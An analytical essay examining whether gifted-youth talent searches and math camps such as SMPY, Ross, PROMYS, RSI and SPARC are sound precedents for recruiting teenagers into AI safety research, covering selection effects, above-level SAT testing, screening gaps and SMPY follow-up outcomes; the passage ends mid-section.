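# Gifted-youth talent searches and math camps as precedents for AI safety recruitment

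## Talent searches, math camps and the case for copying them

A talent search tests large numbers of children to find the few with exceptional ability, then offers them advanced study. A math camp gives teenagers who are well ahead of their classmates several weeks of mathematics that schools do not teach. The United States has had such programs since the 1950s. People who want more researchers working on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have drawn on the students these programs produce, and since 2012 some have run their own camp. The argument is that early selection and a few intense weeks of study helped to produce mathematicians and scientists, so they could help to produce AI safety researchers too.

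### From Terman to SPARC

In 1921 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began testing the intelligence of California schoolchildren to follow the highest scorers through life. The ICPSR data archive's *Terman Life-Cycle Study of Children with High Ability, United States, 1922-1991* (1984) lists a sample of 1,528 children with IQ scores of 135 or more, of whom 812 remained at the last follow-up. Terman also guided his subjects' careers and often meddled in their lives, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

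Arnold Ross started his math camp in 1957, when he headed the mathematics department at the University of Notre Dame and ran a summer course for high school teachers. Some of the teachers insisted that teenagers could not learn abstract ideas. According to *History*, by his successor Daniel Shapiro, Ross responded by inviting several teenagers to his class and letting the teachers watch. The teachers' course dwindled away, but the camp still runs and teaches high school students number theory for six weeks.

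Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It gave twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the SAT, an exam for students four or five years older, and offered high scorers teaching at their own pace. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes a project that combined research with services from the start. Lubinski and Benbow, both psychologists, later directed SMPY, which has followed more than 5,000 people, most of them identified as children.

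The Research Science Institute (RSI) dates from 1984. It belongs to an organization that Admiral Hyman Rickover founded that year to keep the United States competitive in science. RSI is a research apprenticeship for students with one year of high school left. According to MIT News, they attend a week of lectures, then spend four weeks on research under a scientist's guidance.

PROMYS has brought high school students to Boston University for six weeks every summer since 1989. Like Ross, it is an inquiry camp, where students work out mathematics for themselves from problem sets. PROMYS's *Our Programs* lists close copies in Oxford, Padua and India, so at least the format can be copied elsewhere.

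SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, followed in 2012. Davey (2018) reports in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* that its founders, who were AI researchers and safety advocates, invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high school students each summer to two weeks of classes on reasoning, mathematics, AI and many other subjects.

### Why AI safety recruiters look at teenagers

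AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of this work is close to mathematics and computer science, such as working out how a trained network reaches its answers or finding training methods that make a system do what its developers intend. Other people in the field test new models for dangerous behavior or draft rules for the companies that build them.

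AI safety's main training programs take adults. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, puts spending on talent programs so far at $70 million or more and cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026 alone. Teenagers are a small part of this, but interest in them predates all 17 programs in her audit.

Writing for the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) argued in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* for recruiting young people because they are more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, have no career or status to protect yet, and are better at inventing new mathematics. Only the last reason concerns ability, and it is the weakest, since the studies a reader raised in reply don't favor sixteen-year-olds. The reader cited a 1988 review that put mathematicians' most productive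 years around the late twenties or early thirties, then remembered other studies that pointed to middle age.

SPARC's organizers also wanted to influence AI researchers as a whole, not only safety specialists. In their 2015 grant proposal, quoted in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), they argued that the next generation of AI researchers should be "thoughtful, intelligent, safety-conscious individuals." On that view, a student who goes on to build AI systems still counts as a success if they keep the camp's concerns in mind.

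### Hit rate and coverage

Two measures describe how well an early search works. The hit rate is the share of selected young people who later reach a given level of achievement, and coverage is the share of later high achievers the search had selected. A search can score high on one and low on the other.

Suppose a state has 100,000 thirteen-year-olds and a test picks out the top 1,000. Thirty years later, 200 of the 100,000 are leading scientists, including 50 of the chosen thousand. The test's hit rate is 5 percent (50 of the 1,000 chosen), and its coverage is 25 percent (50 of the 200 leading scientists). An enthusiast could correctly say that a chosen child was about 33 times as likely as any other child to become a leading scientist (5 percent against 150 in 99,000), while a sceptic could correctly say that the test missed three out of four leading scientists.

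A stricter cutoff tends to raise the hit rate and lower coverage. If the state had taken only the top 100, and ten of them had become leading scientists, the hit rate would have doubled to 10 percent and coverage would have fallen to 5 percent.

Measuring hit rate and coverage also requires different studies. Researchers can measure a hit rate by following selected children forward, as Terman and Stanley did. Measuring coverage requires starting from accomplished adults, or from a whole population, and finding out who would have passed the test as a child. SMPY took a step in this direction in 1992, when it enrolled a fifth group of 714 graduate students at top-ranked American science, mathematics and engineering departments. Lubinski and Benbow explain that this was partly to check in retrospect how well talent searches identify scientists.

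### Selection effect and treatment effect

The selection effect is the part of alumni success that comes from whom a program admitted, and the treatment effect is the part that the program caused.

Suppose a camp admits 40 students and 20 of them later earn doctorates in mathematics, but 16 would have done so even if they had spent the summer at home. Selection then accounts for 16 of the doctorates and the camp for four. The camp can truthfully report that half its alumni hold doctorates, but it can't know how many would have earned them anyway, because nobody can observe the same 40 students spending that summer at home.

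A researcher has to estimate that missing figure from similar students who did not attend, and applicants who narrowly missed admission are often the best available comparison. If 40 percent of them go on to doctorates, against 50 percent of the alumni, the program's effect is roughly ten percentage points, which is respectable for one summer but much less than a reader of the brochure would expect.

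### The five premises

In these terms the argument from precedent rests on five premises.

1. Exceptional ability is identifiable between the ages of 12 and 17. This is a claim about hit rates.
2. The young people whom a search identifies make up enough of the later leaders to justify concentrating on them. This is a claim about coverage.
3. A program of a few weeks changes what they achieve. This is a claim about treatment effects.
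4. A program can turn them toward a problem that its organizers have chosen. This too is a treatment effect, but on the direction of a career and not on its height.
5. The benefit arrives in time.

An example with invented figures shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose a camp takes 30 students a year, six of whom will turn out capable of leading research, and raises the chance that such a student goes into AI safety from 5 percent to 15 percent. The camp then adds an average of 0.6 leading researchers a year, or three every five years. The six falls toward zero if the admissions test is worthless, and the ten-point gain disappears if the camp doesn't change students' career plans. If the field needs its researchers within three years, these students will arrive too late. Because the quantities multiply, success on one premise cannot make up for failure on another.

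Coverage is not part of that sum, but it matters when choosing between this camp and other uses of the same money. In the invented state, where coverage is 25 percent, a recruiter who looks only at high-scoring teenagers misses three-quarters of the people who will matter, and might do better to wait until more of them can be identified. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post proposed something similar, suggesting that recruiters leave the teaching to the established camps and approach their students when they are a little older.

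Without premise 3, a recruiter can still coherently argue that these students will excel anyway and that a camp need only change what they excel at, but can no longer cite Ross, PROMYS and RSI as precedents. Those programs matter to the argument as cases where a few weeks made a lasting difference. If they only gathered students who would have flourished regardless, they are examples of good admissions, and the belief that a few weeks can redirect a career needs other evidence.

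The older camps provide little evidence on premise 4. Ross and PROMYS teach mathematics to students who came for mathematics. When a commenter asked in 2012 whether SPARC had any reason to expect better results than those two camps, the reply was that those camps teach a different syllabus and "don't put these young students into contact with us." This is a reasonable justification for founding SPARC, but it also implies that the older camps lacked the feature the recruiters cared about most.

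The older programs could also wait decades for results, since a Ross student who does her best mathematics at 40 still counts as a success. A commenter in *Are successes at the IMO a reliable and objective measure* warned that recruiting from the International Mathematical Olympiad involves a lag of at least five to ten years. But in the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, a representative of MATS, a large training program for AI safety researchers, said that the median estimate leaves only "a few years" before AI reaches general human ability. If both estimates are right, premise 5 is hard to defend for a fifteen-year-old.

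### How the premises get confused

Evidence for premise 1 is plentiful, and it is often used to support the other premises too. MIT News' *Top HS Science Students Working Here This Summer*, written for RSI's ninth summer, noted that RSI students had won six of the previous year's national Westinghouse science awards, including first place. But RSI set out to admit the country's most promising science students. If it chose well, we would expect them to win prizes even if it taught them nothing.

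RSI probably did contribute something to those prizes. As the same commenter on olympiad recruiting observed, a high school research project owes part of its success to the adviser who picks the problem and guides the work. That help improves the project but may not affect what the student does at 30.

Terman's data have the reverse problem. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep on Giving*, Terman compromised his findings on later achievement by writing letters of recommendation for many of his subjects. Their success rate therefore reflects some help from Terman as well as the accuracy of his predictions.

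SMPY is easy to confuse in the same way because it both tested children and taught them. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) claim separately that early scores predict adult accomplishment and that educational programs "of sufficient dosage" raise the odds of an exceptional career. The study's long follow-ups bear directly on the first claim, but testing the second requires comparing similar children who did and did not get such programs. A reader impressed by the follow-ups can easily forget to ask for that comparison.

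Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety work, had the same gap in its reasoning when it gave SPARC $304,000 in 2016. It acknowledged that the program's impact was hard to assess, since SPARC was only a few years old and its students were still in high school. But SPARC clearly attracted unusually talented students, and Open Philanthropy thought highly of several instructors. It judged that a stronger SPARC could lead some of these students to causes it supported. The grant was a defensible bet, and Open Philanthropy explained its reasons openly, but the benefit it hoped for depended on premise 4, and its strongest evidence was for premise 1.

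Programs for adults have not done better, and none of the 17 that Thomas-Walters audited had published any comparison group. In a MATS survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. All 17 programs score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each already has the list of narrowly rejected applicants it would need for a comparison.

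## How an exam written for older students ranks gifted twelve-year-olds

American schools' annual achievement tests are too easy to pick out an exceptional child. Test writers aim them at a whole grade, so the most able pupils answer nearly everything correctly and their scores bunch at the top, a problem psychologists call the ceiling. Above-level testing, the method behind Stanley's talent search, avoids this ceiling by giving children an exam written for older students. SMPY's evidence for premise 1 depends on this method.

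### From the school test to the SAT

Stanley's search had two stages. Almost every child first had to score in the top 3 percent on a test that schools already gave, such as the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who qualified could then take the SAT, a college entrance exam, in seventh or eighth grade. In Stanley's day, the SAT had a math section and a verbal section, each scored from 200 to 800.

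The second stage, the SAT, revealed differences among children who had looked equally good at school. Lubinski and Benbow report that seventh and eighth graders from the top 3 percent had the same distribution of SAT scores as high school students. Several scored above the admissions cutoffs of many elite universities, while others scored far lower.

SMPY used the scores to define its first three cohorts, each more selective than the last. A child could qualify on either section.

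| Cohort | Years identified | Members | Qualifying score | Share of children who reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972–1974 | 2,188 | 390 in mathematics or 370 verbal | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1976–1979 | 778 | 500 in mathematics or 430 verbal | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1980–1983 | 501 | 700 in mathematics or 630 verbal | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1992–1997 | 1,130 | Top 3 percent on part of a school test | 3 in 100 |

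The lowest cutoffs, 390 and 370, were the average scores of a random sample of high school girls. Stanley found most of the first cohort in Maryland, especially around Baltimore, but the third had to be recruited nationally because children at that level are so rare. Many members of the fourth cohort also took the SAT and met the second cohort's standard. Because a verbal score alone was enough to qualify, many people in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth are stronger verbally than in math.

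Suppose two twelve-year-olds, Anna and Beth, live in a state with 100,000 children their age. Each gets 59 of 60 questions right on a school mathematics test, so their teacher reasonably concludes that they are equally good and puts them in the same advanced class. Then both take the SAT, and Anna scores 450 in mathematics while Beth scores 700. Anna's score meets the first cohort's cutoff but not the second's, so between 500 and 1,000 children in the state do as well as she does, compared with about ten who do as well as Beth.

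Lubinski and Benbow say that children who score 500 before age 13 can learn a full high school course in three weeks at a summer program, and that those who score 700 can learn at least twice as much in the same time. A class that suits Anna will therefore bore Beth. The two groups' careers also differ, as the next section describes. A gap of 250 points is too wide to be explained by luck on the day. Luck could explain the gap between two children who score 490 and 510, although only the second would have joined the second cohort.

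The school test also doesn't show what a child is best at. A bright twelve-year-old who gets the top score in every subject seems equally good at all of them, and adults tend to conclude that she could do anything. Her SAT scores for mathematics and verbal reasoning, however, often differ clearly.

### Reasoning about untaught material

Stanley's successors see an advantage in testing children on mathematics that nobody has taught them. Few of the children had studied algebra, so most couldn't answer an algebra question by remembering a method.

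Lubinski and Benbow argue that the SAT is closer to a test of reasoning for talent-search children than for the older students it was meant for, because the children have to work out methods that the older students have already been taught. Suppose a question gives the sum of three consecutive whole numbers as 72 and asks for the largest. A seventeen-year-old can get the point by writing n + (n + 1) + (n + 2) = 72 and solving for n, as she has done many times in class. A twelve-year-old who has never seen an equation might get it by noticing that the middle number must be a third of the total, which is 24, so the largest is 25.

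This argument assumes that the children are equally untaught. A girl whose father taught her algebra can get the same score as one who worked it out alone, and nobody can tell from the scores which girl was taught. This was a modest problem in 1972, when few seventh graders had studied the material, but it is bigger wherever families start algebra early or buy SAT practice books to help their children get into a summer program. The argument also fits the mathematics section better than the verbal one, because reasoning is of limited help with a word a child has never seen.

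Even so, the school test is worse in this respect. It covers what teachers are supposed to have taught, so a child with a poor teacher loses marks because of the teaching.

### What the SAT leaves out

Engineers, chemists and surgeons need spatial ability, which is the ability to picture how objects look when they turn, fold or fit together. The SAT hardly tests it. In the late 1970s, researchers gave spatial tests to 563 thirteen-year-olds who had scored in the top 0.5 percent on the SAT. More than 30 years later, *Creativity and Technical Innovation* reported which of them held patents or had published in three classes of refereed journal. The two SAT scores accounted for 10.8 percent of the variance in these outcomes among the 563 people, and the spatial scores accounted for a further 7.6 percent.

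The comparison somewhat favors the spatial tests. Everyone in the group had already done extremely well on the SAT, so their scores varied less than those of children in general and could explain less. Nobody had selected them for spatial ability, so it could vary freely. On the other hand, the sample left out children with superb spatial ability and ordinary SAT scores, so the researchers could not measure what the search lost by ignoring them. They did establish that two children with the same SAT scores can have different prospects as inventors, and that a cheap extra test picks up some of the difference.

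The Johns Hopkins Center for Talented Youth, a talent search that grew out of Stanley's work, lets students from fifth grade up qualify on a spatial test battery instead of a reasoning test, according to Prometric, the company that administers both.

The SAT and the spatial tests together left more than 80 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance comes from chance and some from what people want to do. Lubinski and Benbow use a theory from career counseling in which people stay in a field only if they can do the work and the work gives them what they value. Their early signs of a future scientist include an interest in investigation and a liking for theory, as well as mathematical and spatial ability. A two-hour exam measures only some of the abilities and doesn't measure the interests.

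### Children who never sit the test

By the mid-2000s, more than 200,000 American adolescents a year were taking above-level tests through talent searches. Each needed a school that gave the qualifying test and an adult who accepted the invitation to the above-level one. Children without such an adult don't appear in the results, so a talent search can't tell from its own records how many it has missed.

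*Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) describes what happened when a Florida school district began to screen every second grader for its gifted program. A grant record from the Institute of Education Sciences (2011) identifies the district as Broward County. Before 2005, a child entered the program only after a parent or teacher had asked for an IQ test. State law required a score of 130, or 116 for children who were still learning English or whose family income qualified them for free or reduced-price school lunches. Despite the lower threshold, only 28 percent of gifted third graders were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60 percent of all third graders. Thirteen schools had no gifted third graders.

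In spring 2005, teachers gave all second graders a nonverbal reasoning test that took less than an hour. Children with high scores were referred for the usual IQ test, and the IQ cutoff did not change. The share of third graders in the gifted program rose from 3.3 percent to 5.5 percent. Among poor children and English learners, it tripled from 1.4 percent to 4.3 percent. After adjusting for existing trends, Card and Giuliano estimate that screening raised this group's odds of a place by 174 percent. The corresponding increase was 118 percent for Hispanic children, 74 percent for Black children and 12 percent for white children. All 140 of the larger elementary schools now had at least one gifted third grader.

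The poor children and English learners found only by screening had an average IQ of 124.5, and a fifth of them scored 130 or more, which would have qualified them under the stricter rule for everyone else. Their average IQ was about the same as that of the children whom adults would have put forward anyway, but they had lower marks than those children on the state's reading and mathematics tests. Card and Giuliano suspect that parents and teachers overlook a clever child whose schoolwork is only fairly good.

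The newly identified poor children and English learners averaged 0.81 standard deviations above the district mean on the state tests, which puts a typical one at about the 79th percentile. Stanley's search began with the top 3 percent on a similar test. Most of these children would have been ruled out before anyone offered them the SAT, so inviting more families would not have helped them.

It is less certain how far this applies to the search for future mathematicians. An IQ of 116 puts a child in roughly the top seventh of the population, while the third SMPY cohort was the top one in 10,000. The children in the study were about eight, and all came from one district, which used a nonverbal test and an unusually clear IQ rule. Among children who were neither poor nor learning English, the rise after adjusting for trends was 0.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. So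 the old system missed many able poor children and perhaps few richer ones, and these data don't show what share of the very ablest it missed.

The district cut its budget for IQ testing in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the gifted share had fallen back to where it started. This may have harmed the children who were missed. Card, Chyn and Giuliano (2026) compared disadvantaged students just above and just below the IQ cutoff in a large Florida district and found that boys in the gifted program were 60 percent more likely to enroll in college.

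### Olympiads, proof problems and application files

Math camps and research programs rarely rely on an SAT score alone, and recruiters who want strong mathematicians often look first at olympiads. At the International Mathematical Olympiad each country's team of up to six students works on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours a day. The exam has no ceiling problem, since few contestants solve everything. But it reverses the reasoning behind above-level testing. Stanley's successors valued the SAT because the children had not prepared for the material, whereas olympiad contestants train for years on problems of a recognizable type. A medal therefore reflects talent, coaching and hard work together, and a student whose school has no math club may never enter the first round. For a recruiter who wants people already good at difficult mathematics, this may not matter much.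 It matters more to someone who hopes to find students whom others have missed. (Whether medalists go on to important research is a separate question, which the section on coverage takes up.)

Ross and PROMYS instead send applicants a set of problems to work on at home. PROMYS's *Application Problem Set* (2026) has eight problems, all solvable with ordinary high school mathematics, and suggests that applicants might spend a month or more on them. Applicants don't have to solve them all, because the readers want to see how a student experiments, guesses and tries to prove the guess.

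The first problem shows what they can learn from an answer. It begins with three sums of cubes:

1³ + 5³ + 3³ = 153

16³ + 50³ + 33³ = 165033

166³ + 500³ + 333³ = 166500333

Anyone with a calculator can fill in the right-hand sides. A more alert applicant notices that each total consists of the three original numbers written side by side, and correctly predicts that 1666, 5000 and 3333 will give 166650003333. The hard part is proving that the pattern always holds. One way is to let N stand for 10, 100, 1000 and so on, so that the three numbers are always (N − 4)/6, N/2 and (N − 1)/3. Writing them side by side means multiplying the first by N² and the second by N, then adding all three. With a page of algebra, the applicant can show that this total and the sum of the cubes both equal (N³ − N² + 2N − 2)/6. A reader learns more about an applicant from calculator work alone, or from a correct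 guess with no proof, than from a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test.

Unlike a timed exam, a problem set also tests whether a teenager enjoys this kind of work enough to give up several weekends to it. This helps the camps, because an able but uninterested student would be miserable doing six weeks of number theory. It also adds to the selection effect, since the students who arrive are already unusually keen.

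Besides the problems, Ross Program's *Application & Financial Aid* lists short essays, a video, a transcript and a teacher's recommendation, and gives the fee as $7,500, with aid for families who need it. Ross accepted about 15 percent of those who completed an application in 2023, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Canada/USA Mathcamp, another summer camp, has sometimes admitted students who could do only half the problems on its Qualifying Quiz, or fewer. According to Mathcamp's *Instructions*, staff grade the quizzes by applicant number and look at the names later so that they think only about the mathematics.

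The Research Science Institute selects students by reviewing their applications, which include essays, two references, a transcript and test scores, according to Borderless' directory entry, *Research Science Institute (RSI)*. A high school's guide for its own students, also titled *Research Science Institute (RSI)*, lists the criteria as performance in and out of class, passion for science or mathematics, and promise of future leadership. This approach suits a program in which students join a working scientist's project, since a good reference can describe persistence or laboratory skill that no exam would show. It also favors students who have already had a laboratory, a science fair or an attentive teacher. The Florida teachers who failed to nominate able children were making a different kind of judgment from a referee who writes about a student she knows well. But a student no teacher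 has noticed will struggle to get two strong letters. Ross and PROMYS have the same problem to a lesser degree, since each asks for only one.

### Talent searches since Duke's withdrawal

Duke University's Talent Identification Program ran one of the largest talent searches. It served more than three million students in 40 years, many of them through a search that used college entrance exams. In October 2020, Duke announced that it would cut 75 jobs at the program and permanently end the search (Boyd, *Duke TIP to lay off 75 staff members, end Academic Talent Search*, 2020). A university vice president blamed the pandemic, which had forced Duke to cancel its residential summer courses. That explains the layoffs, but it doesn't fully explain why Duke ended the search permanently while planning new online courses for the following summer and promising "new ways to identify students" on its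 website.

Students now need a grade average of at least 3.0, roughly a B, to attend Duke's summer courses, according to Duke Pre-College's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The requirement is a sensible check that a student can keep up, but using it to find exceptional talent brings back the ceiling that Stanley was trying to escape, since Anna and Beth would both have straight As.

In 2021 the College Board, which owns the SAT, stopped registering children under 13 and ended its arrangements with the talent searches. A Johns Hopkins program for the highest-scoring children, which had always relied on the SAT, suspended new admissions. Younger children can now register again if a parent submits a consent form, as College Board's *Students Under 13* explains, but by then several searches had switched to other tests.

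Northwestern University's Center for Talent Development (CTD) had dropped the name of its Midwest talent search by the 2021–22 school year but kept the testing, according to its *CTD Assessment Guide* (2022). It now offers a choice of above-level exams, some of which children take at home with a supervisor watching online, according to its *Above-Grade-Level Assessment*. Students without the required scores can apply to its courses with a CTD portfolio instead. Baylor University in Texas has started its own above-level search, which Baylor Magazine's *Talent Discovery* presents as an extension of 38 years of summer programs. *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025), a journal article, applies the lessons of the university searches to testing in ordinary schools, which could reach children whose parents have never heard of a talent search.

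Families still want these tests. The Davidson Institute, a nonprofit for profoundly gifted students, works with Northwestern to test third to fifth graders at home, and all four of its fall 2026 dates filled up. According to its *Grade 6-10 Above-Grade Level Testing Partnership*, the institute tests older children with practice versions of the SAT and ACT rather than the official exams.

The SMPY follow-ups concern children who took the SAT in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. A program that admits students on a portfolio or a B average uses a different selection method, so citing the follow-ups to support it relies on evidence about something else. The newer above-level exams are closer to the method SMPY used, though cheating is easier on a practice test taken at home than it was in an exam hall.

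### Application problems and AI

AI models can now solve and write proofs for the kind of problems that camps send out. This undermines the take-home problem set more than any other filter, because its value depends on a month of unsupervised work. Application essays have the same weakness, but olympiads do not, because contestants work with pen and paper in a supervised room.

For 2026 the camps responded by banning AI and asking applicants for evidence that the work was their own. PROMYS prohibited all AI tools, and its *Student Application* tells students to keep their scratch work and warns that staff may interview them about their solutions. Mathcamp's *Policy on Getting Help* allows textbooks, Wikipedia, computer algebra and programs that applicants write themselves, but forbids any use of AI, even to write code. A student who cheats can never attend. Applicants must also list the resources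 they used for each problem and upload their scratch work, preferably every few days, to a system that timestamps each file.

Asking for scratch work is clever because a real investigation leaves wrong turns and abandoned ideas that don't appear in a polished proof. A student willing to submit an AI's proof could also ask for two weeks of plausible mistakes and copy them out by hand. But that takes patience and planning, so the request probably deters applicants who are only tempted just before the deadline. It is also some trouble for honest applicants, and Mathcamp is careful to assure them that the notes needn't make sense.

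An interview is harder to fake than take-home problems. MIT PRIMES, a year-long research program for high school students, interviews everyone on its shortlist online, and staff may ask about applicants' solutions and the mathematics books they claim to have read, according to its *How to Apply*. A student who has copied a proof will usually struggle to explain why an obvious alternative fails. But interviews take staff time, so a camp can hold them only for applicants who have already done well on paper. By then, an honest student may have lost her place on the shortlist to someone who used AI. Interviews also favor students who think quickly in front of a stranger, and take-home problems were valuable partly because they gave slow, careful thinkers a chance.

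Other contests allow some use of AI. The USA Mathematical Talent Search, a take-home proof competition, lets students ask an AI for general background, such as useful facts about right triangles, but its *Rules* forbid using AI for any specific step of a solution. According to an MIT guide for PRIMES students, two research competitions, the Regeneron Science Talent Search and the Davidson competition, permit AI in the research project if the student discloses it, but warn against using it to answer application questions or draft the report. A teenager could therefore have to do mathematics without AI in a February contest and still use it openly in her research for the rest of the year.

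## What the children found by the talent search had achieved by middle age

A high SAT score at 12 or 13 predicts an unusually successful career. Over about 40 years, the children SMPY found earned doctorates, patents and professorships at many times the rate of other Americans, and those with the highest scores generally did best. This strongly supports premise 1. But most of the children did not become researchers, and SMPY's comparison of its most able children with graduate students gives a recruiter some reason to wait until people are in their twenties.

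### The first two cohorts at about 50

In 2012 and early 2013, SMPY surveyed members of its first two cohorts who had scored in the top 1 percent in mathematics by age 13. Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell reported the results for 1,037 men and 613 women in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014). The first cohort was 53 years old on average and the second was 48. About 72 percent of the people SMPY tried to reach took part.

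Of these 1,650 people, 4.1 percent had tenure (a permanent post) at a major research university. Another 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 percent were attorneys at major firms or organizations. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, obtained 681 patents and won $358 million in grants. The comparison group was the general population. About 8 percent of the 1,650 held a patent, compared with roughly 1 percent of Americans. In the first cohort, a third of the men and a quarter of the women had doctorates, compared with just under 2 percent of Americans.

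The totals are less informative than the percentages, because a few people produced most of the output. Three-quarters of the group had never published a refereed article, so about 400 people wrote all 7,572. Grant money was even more concentrated. About 22 men in the first cohort had won $241 million from the National Institutes of Health, two-thirds of what all 1,650 people had raised. If SMPY had missed those 22, the grant total would have been $117 million, but the percentages would hardly have changed.

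Andrew Gelman (2014), a statistician who joined the second cohort at age 11, discussed the paper on his blog. He was stunned that 15 percent of his group were "chief executives" and wondered whether the category included people who ran their own small businesses. He also doubted that only one married man in a hundred earned more than $400,000 in a group with so many doctors and executives. The journal later published a correction to the income graph, which showed the top tenth of earners, not the top hundredth.

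Gelman also objected to reporting the percentages to a decimal place, since chance alone could easily have moved most of them by a point or more. The people who didn't reply could affect the figures as much as chance. If none of them had tenure at a research university, the true rate would be about 3 percent instead of 4.1. That would still be far above the rate for the general population, where about one person in 50 has a doctorate of any kind.

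### The top 1 in 10,000, at SMPY and at Duke

In 2013 Kell, Lubinski and Benbow reported what 320 people (253 men and 67 women) from SMPY's third cohort, the top 1 in 10,000, had achieved by about age 38. They took information on degrees from a survey completed at about 34, then used Google and a publications database to find jobs, awards, patents and articles.

Forty-four percent had a PhD, a medical degree or a law degree. About 11 percent had tenure, including 7.5 percent at research-intensive universities, and 15 percent held a patent. Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?* lists some of the more striking careers, including a person who advised an American president on national policy. It also shows that, as in the older cohorts, a few people accounted for a large share of some achievements. Seven people had won nearly $20 million in grants, more than 77 percent of the group's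 total, and one person accounted for 500 musical productions, more than half of those reported.

The 44 percent figure for doctorates is uncertain, so "about half" is a fair summary. An earlier paper used the same survey with 60 more respondents and found that 52 percent had doctorates. Both figures could be right only if nearly all of those 60 people had doctorates, so the two papers probably counted degrees differently. When SMPY surveyed the cohort again in 2017 and 2018, 51 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women who replied had doctorates.

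Vanderbilt also includes the economist Susan Athey and the mathematician Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal at 31, in this top group. A recruiter might reasonably value one Tao more than 50 ordinary professors. But Tao had a master's degree at 16 and a PhD at 21, so any mathematics department could have identified him without a talent search.

SMPY may have found an unusually fortunate group in the 2013 results. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) checked this with 259 people whom Duke's talent search had identified at the same level of ability. By age 40, 37 percent had doctorates, 7.5 percent had tenure and 9 percent held patents. The table compares the two groups, using figures reproduced in Lubinski and Benbow's review.

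| Accomplishment | SMPY, by about 38 | Duke, by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Patent | 15% | 9% |
| Refereed article | 24% | 39% |
| National Science Foundation grant | 6% | 4% |

The Duke group did worse on every measure except articles. Some of the difference may come from the method, since the researchers gathered the Duke outcomes through web searches, not a survey, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers confirm link between high test scores in adolescence and adult accomplishments* (2016). A search can miss a degree, especially for someone with a common name or a new surname. It is harder to see why searching would find more authors in the Duke group, unless the two teams defined or looked for articles differently.

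Even so, the replication succeeded, since both searches found children who went on to earn doctorates at around 20 times the national rate. The rate of tenure at research universities, which matters most to a research recruiter, is less certain, because it was about one in 13 in the SMPY group and one in 23 in the Duke group. The Duke study followed different people, but its investigators were largely the same as SMPY's.

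### Whether more ability keeps helping

Lubinski and Benbow point out that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1 percent, just as the tallest 1 percent of adults includes people a little over the cutoff and a few who are far taller. Many people believe that intelligence matters only up to a point, and that beyond it success depends on effort, character or luck. If that were true of mathematical talent, a recruiter could set the bar at the top 1 percent and ignore differences above it. Lubinski and Benbow argue that this belief survived because earlier researchers used small samples, gave tests with low ceilings and measured outcomes that were too common.

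Researchers tested whether higher ability stops making a difference above some threshold by dividing more than 2,300 SMPY participants into four quarters by their combined SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was well ahead of the bottom quarter in rare accomplishments such as doctorates, scientific articles, patents and very high incomes. The bottom quarter still did much better than the general population. An earlier analysis of 1,975 participants, using mathematics scores alone, also found that the top quarter had more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 leading American universities than the bottom quarter.

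The surveys at about age 50 show roughly how large these differences were. In each cell, the first figure is for men and the second for women. "Technical" here excludes biology and medicine.

| Reached by about age 50 | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 200 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 33% / 25% | 40% / 38% | 51% / 60% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 5% / 1% | 6% / 2% | 10% / 13% |
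| Refereed article in a technical field | 11% / 4% | 18% / 6% | 28% / 8% |
| Patent | 7% / 3% | 17% / 4% | 19% / 6% |

Most of the rates rise from left to right, and some more than double. Patents are a partial exception: men in the top 1 in 10,000 were hardly more likely to hold one than men in the top 1 in 200. One reason is that children could enter the highest group on a verbal score, while everyone in the other two groups had scored highly in mathematics. When SMPY excluded those who had qualified on a verbal score from an earlier survey of the highest group, the share with a patent rose from 14.5 to 19 percent.

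Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 people from the top 1 percent by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, so higher degrees alone do not explain the high scorers' achievements. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern also holds after allowing for the quality of the university.

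There is no sign of a threshold above which higher scores stop mattering, so a recruiter who can test children accurately should prefer the higher scorers. But even in the highest-scoring group, about nine in ten people did not have tenure at a research university by age 50, and nearly three-quarters of the men had never published in a technical field.

### Family advantage and the missing control group

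Premise 1 requires only that the score predicts the career, whether the score reflects inborn talent, good schools or ambitious parents. These follow-ups therefore don't need a randomized control group to measure what share of high scorers succeeded, although they can't show that ability alone caused the success.

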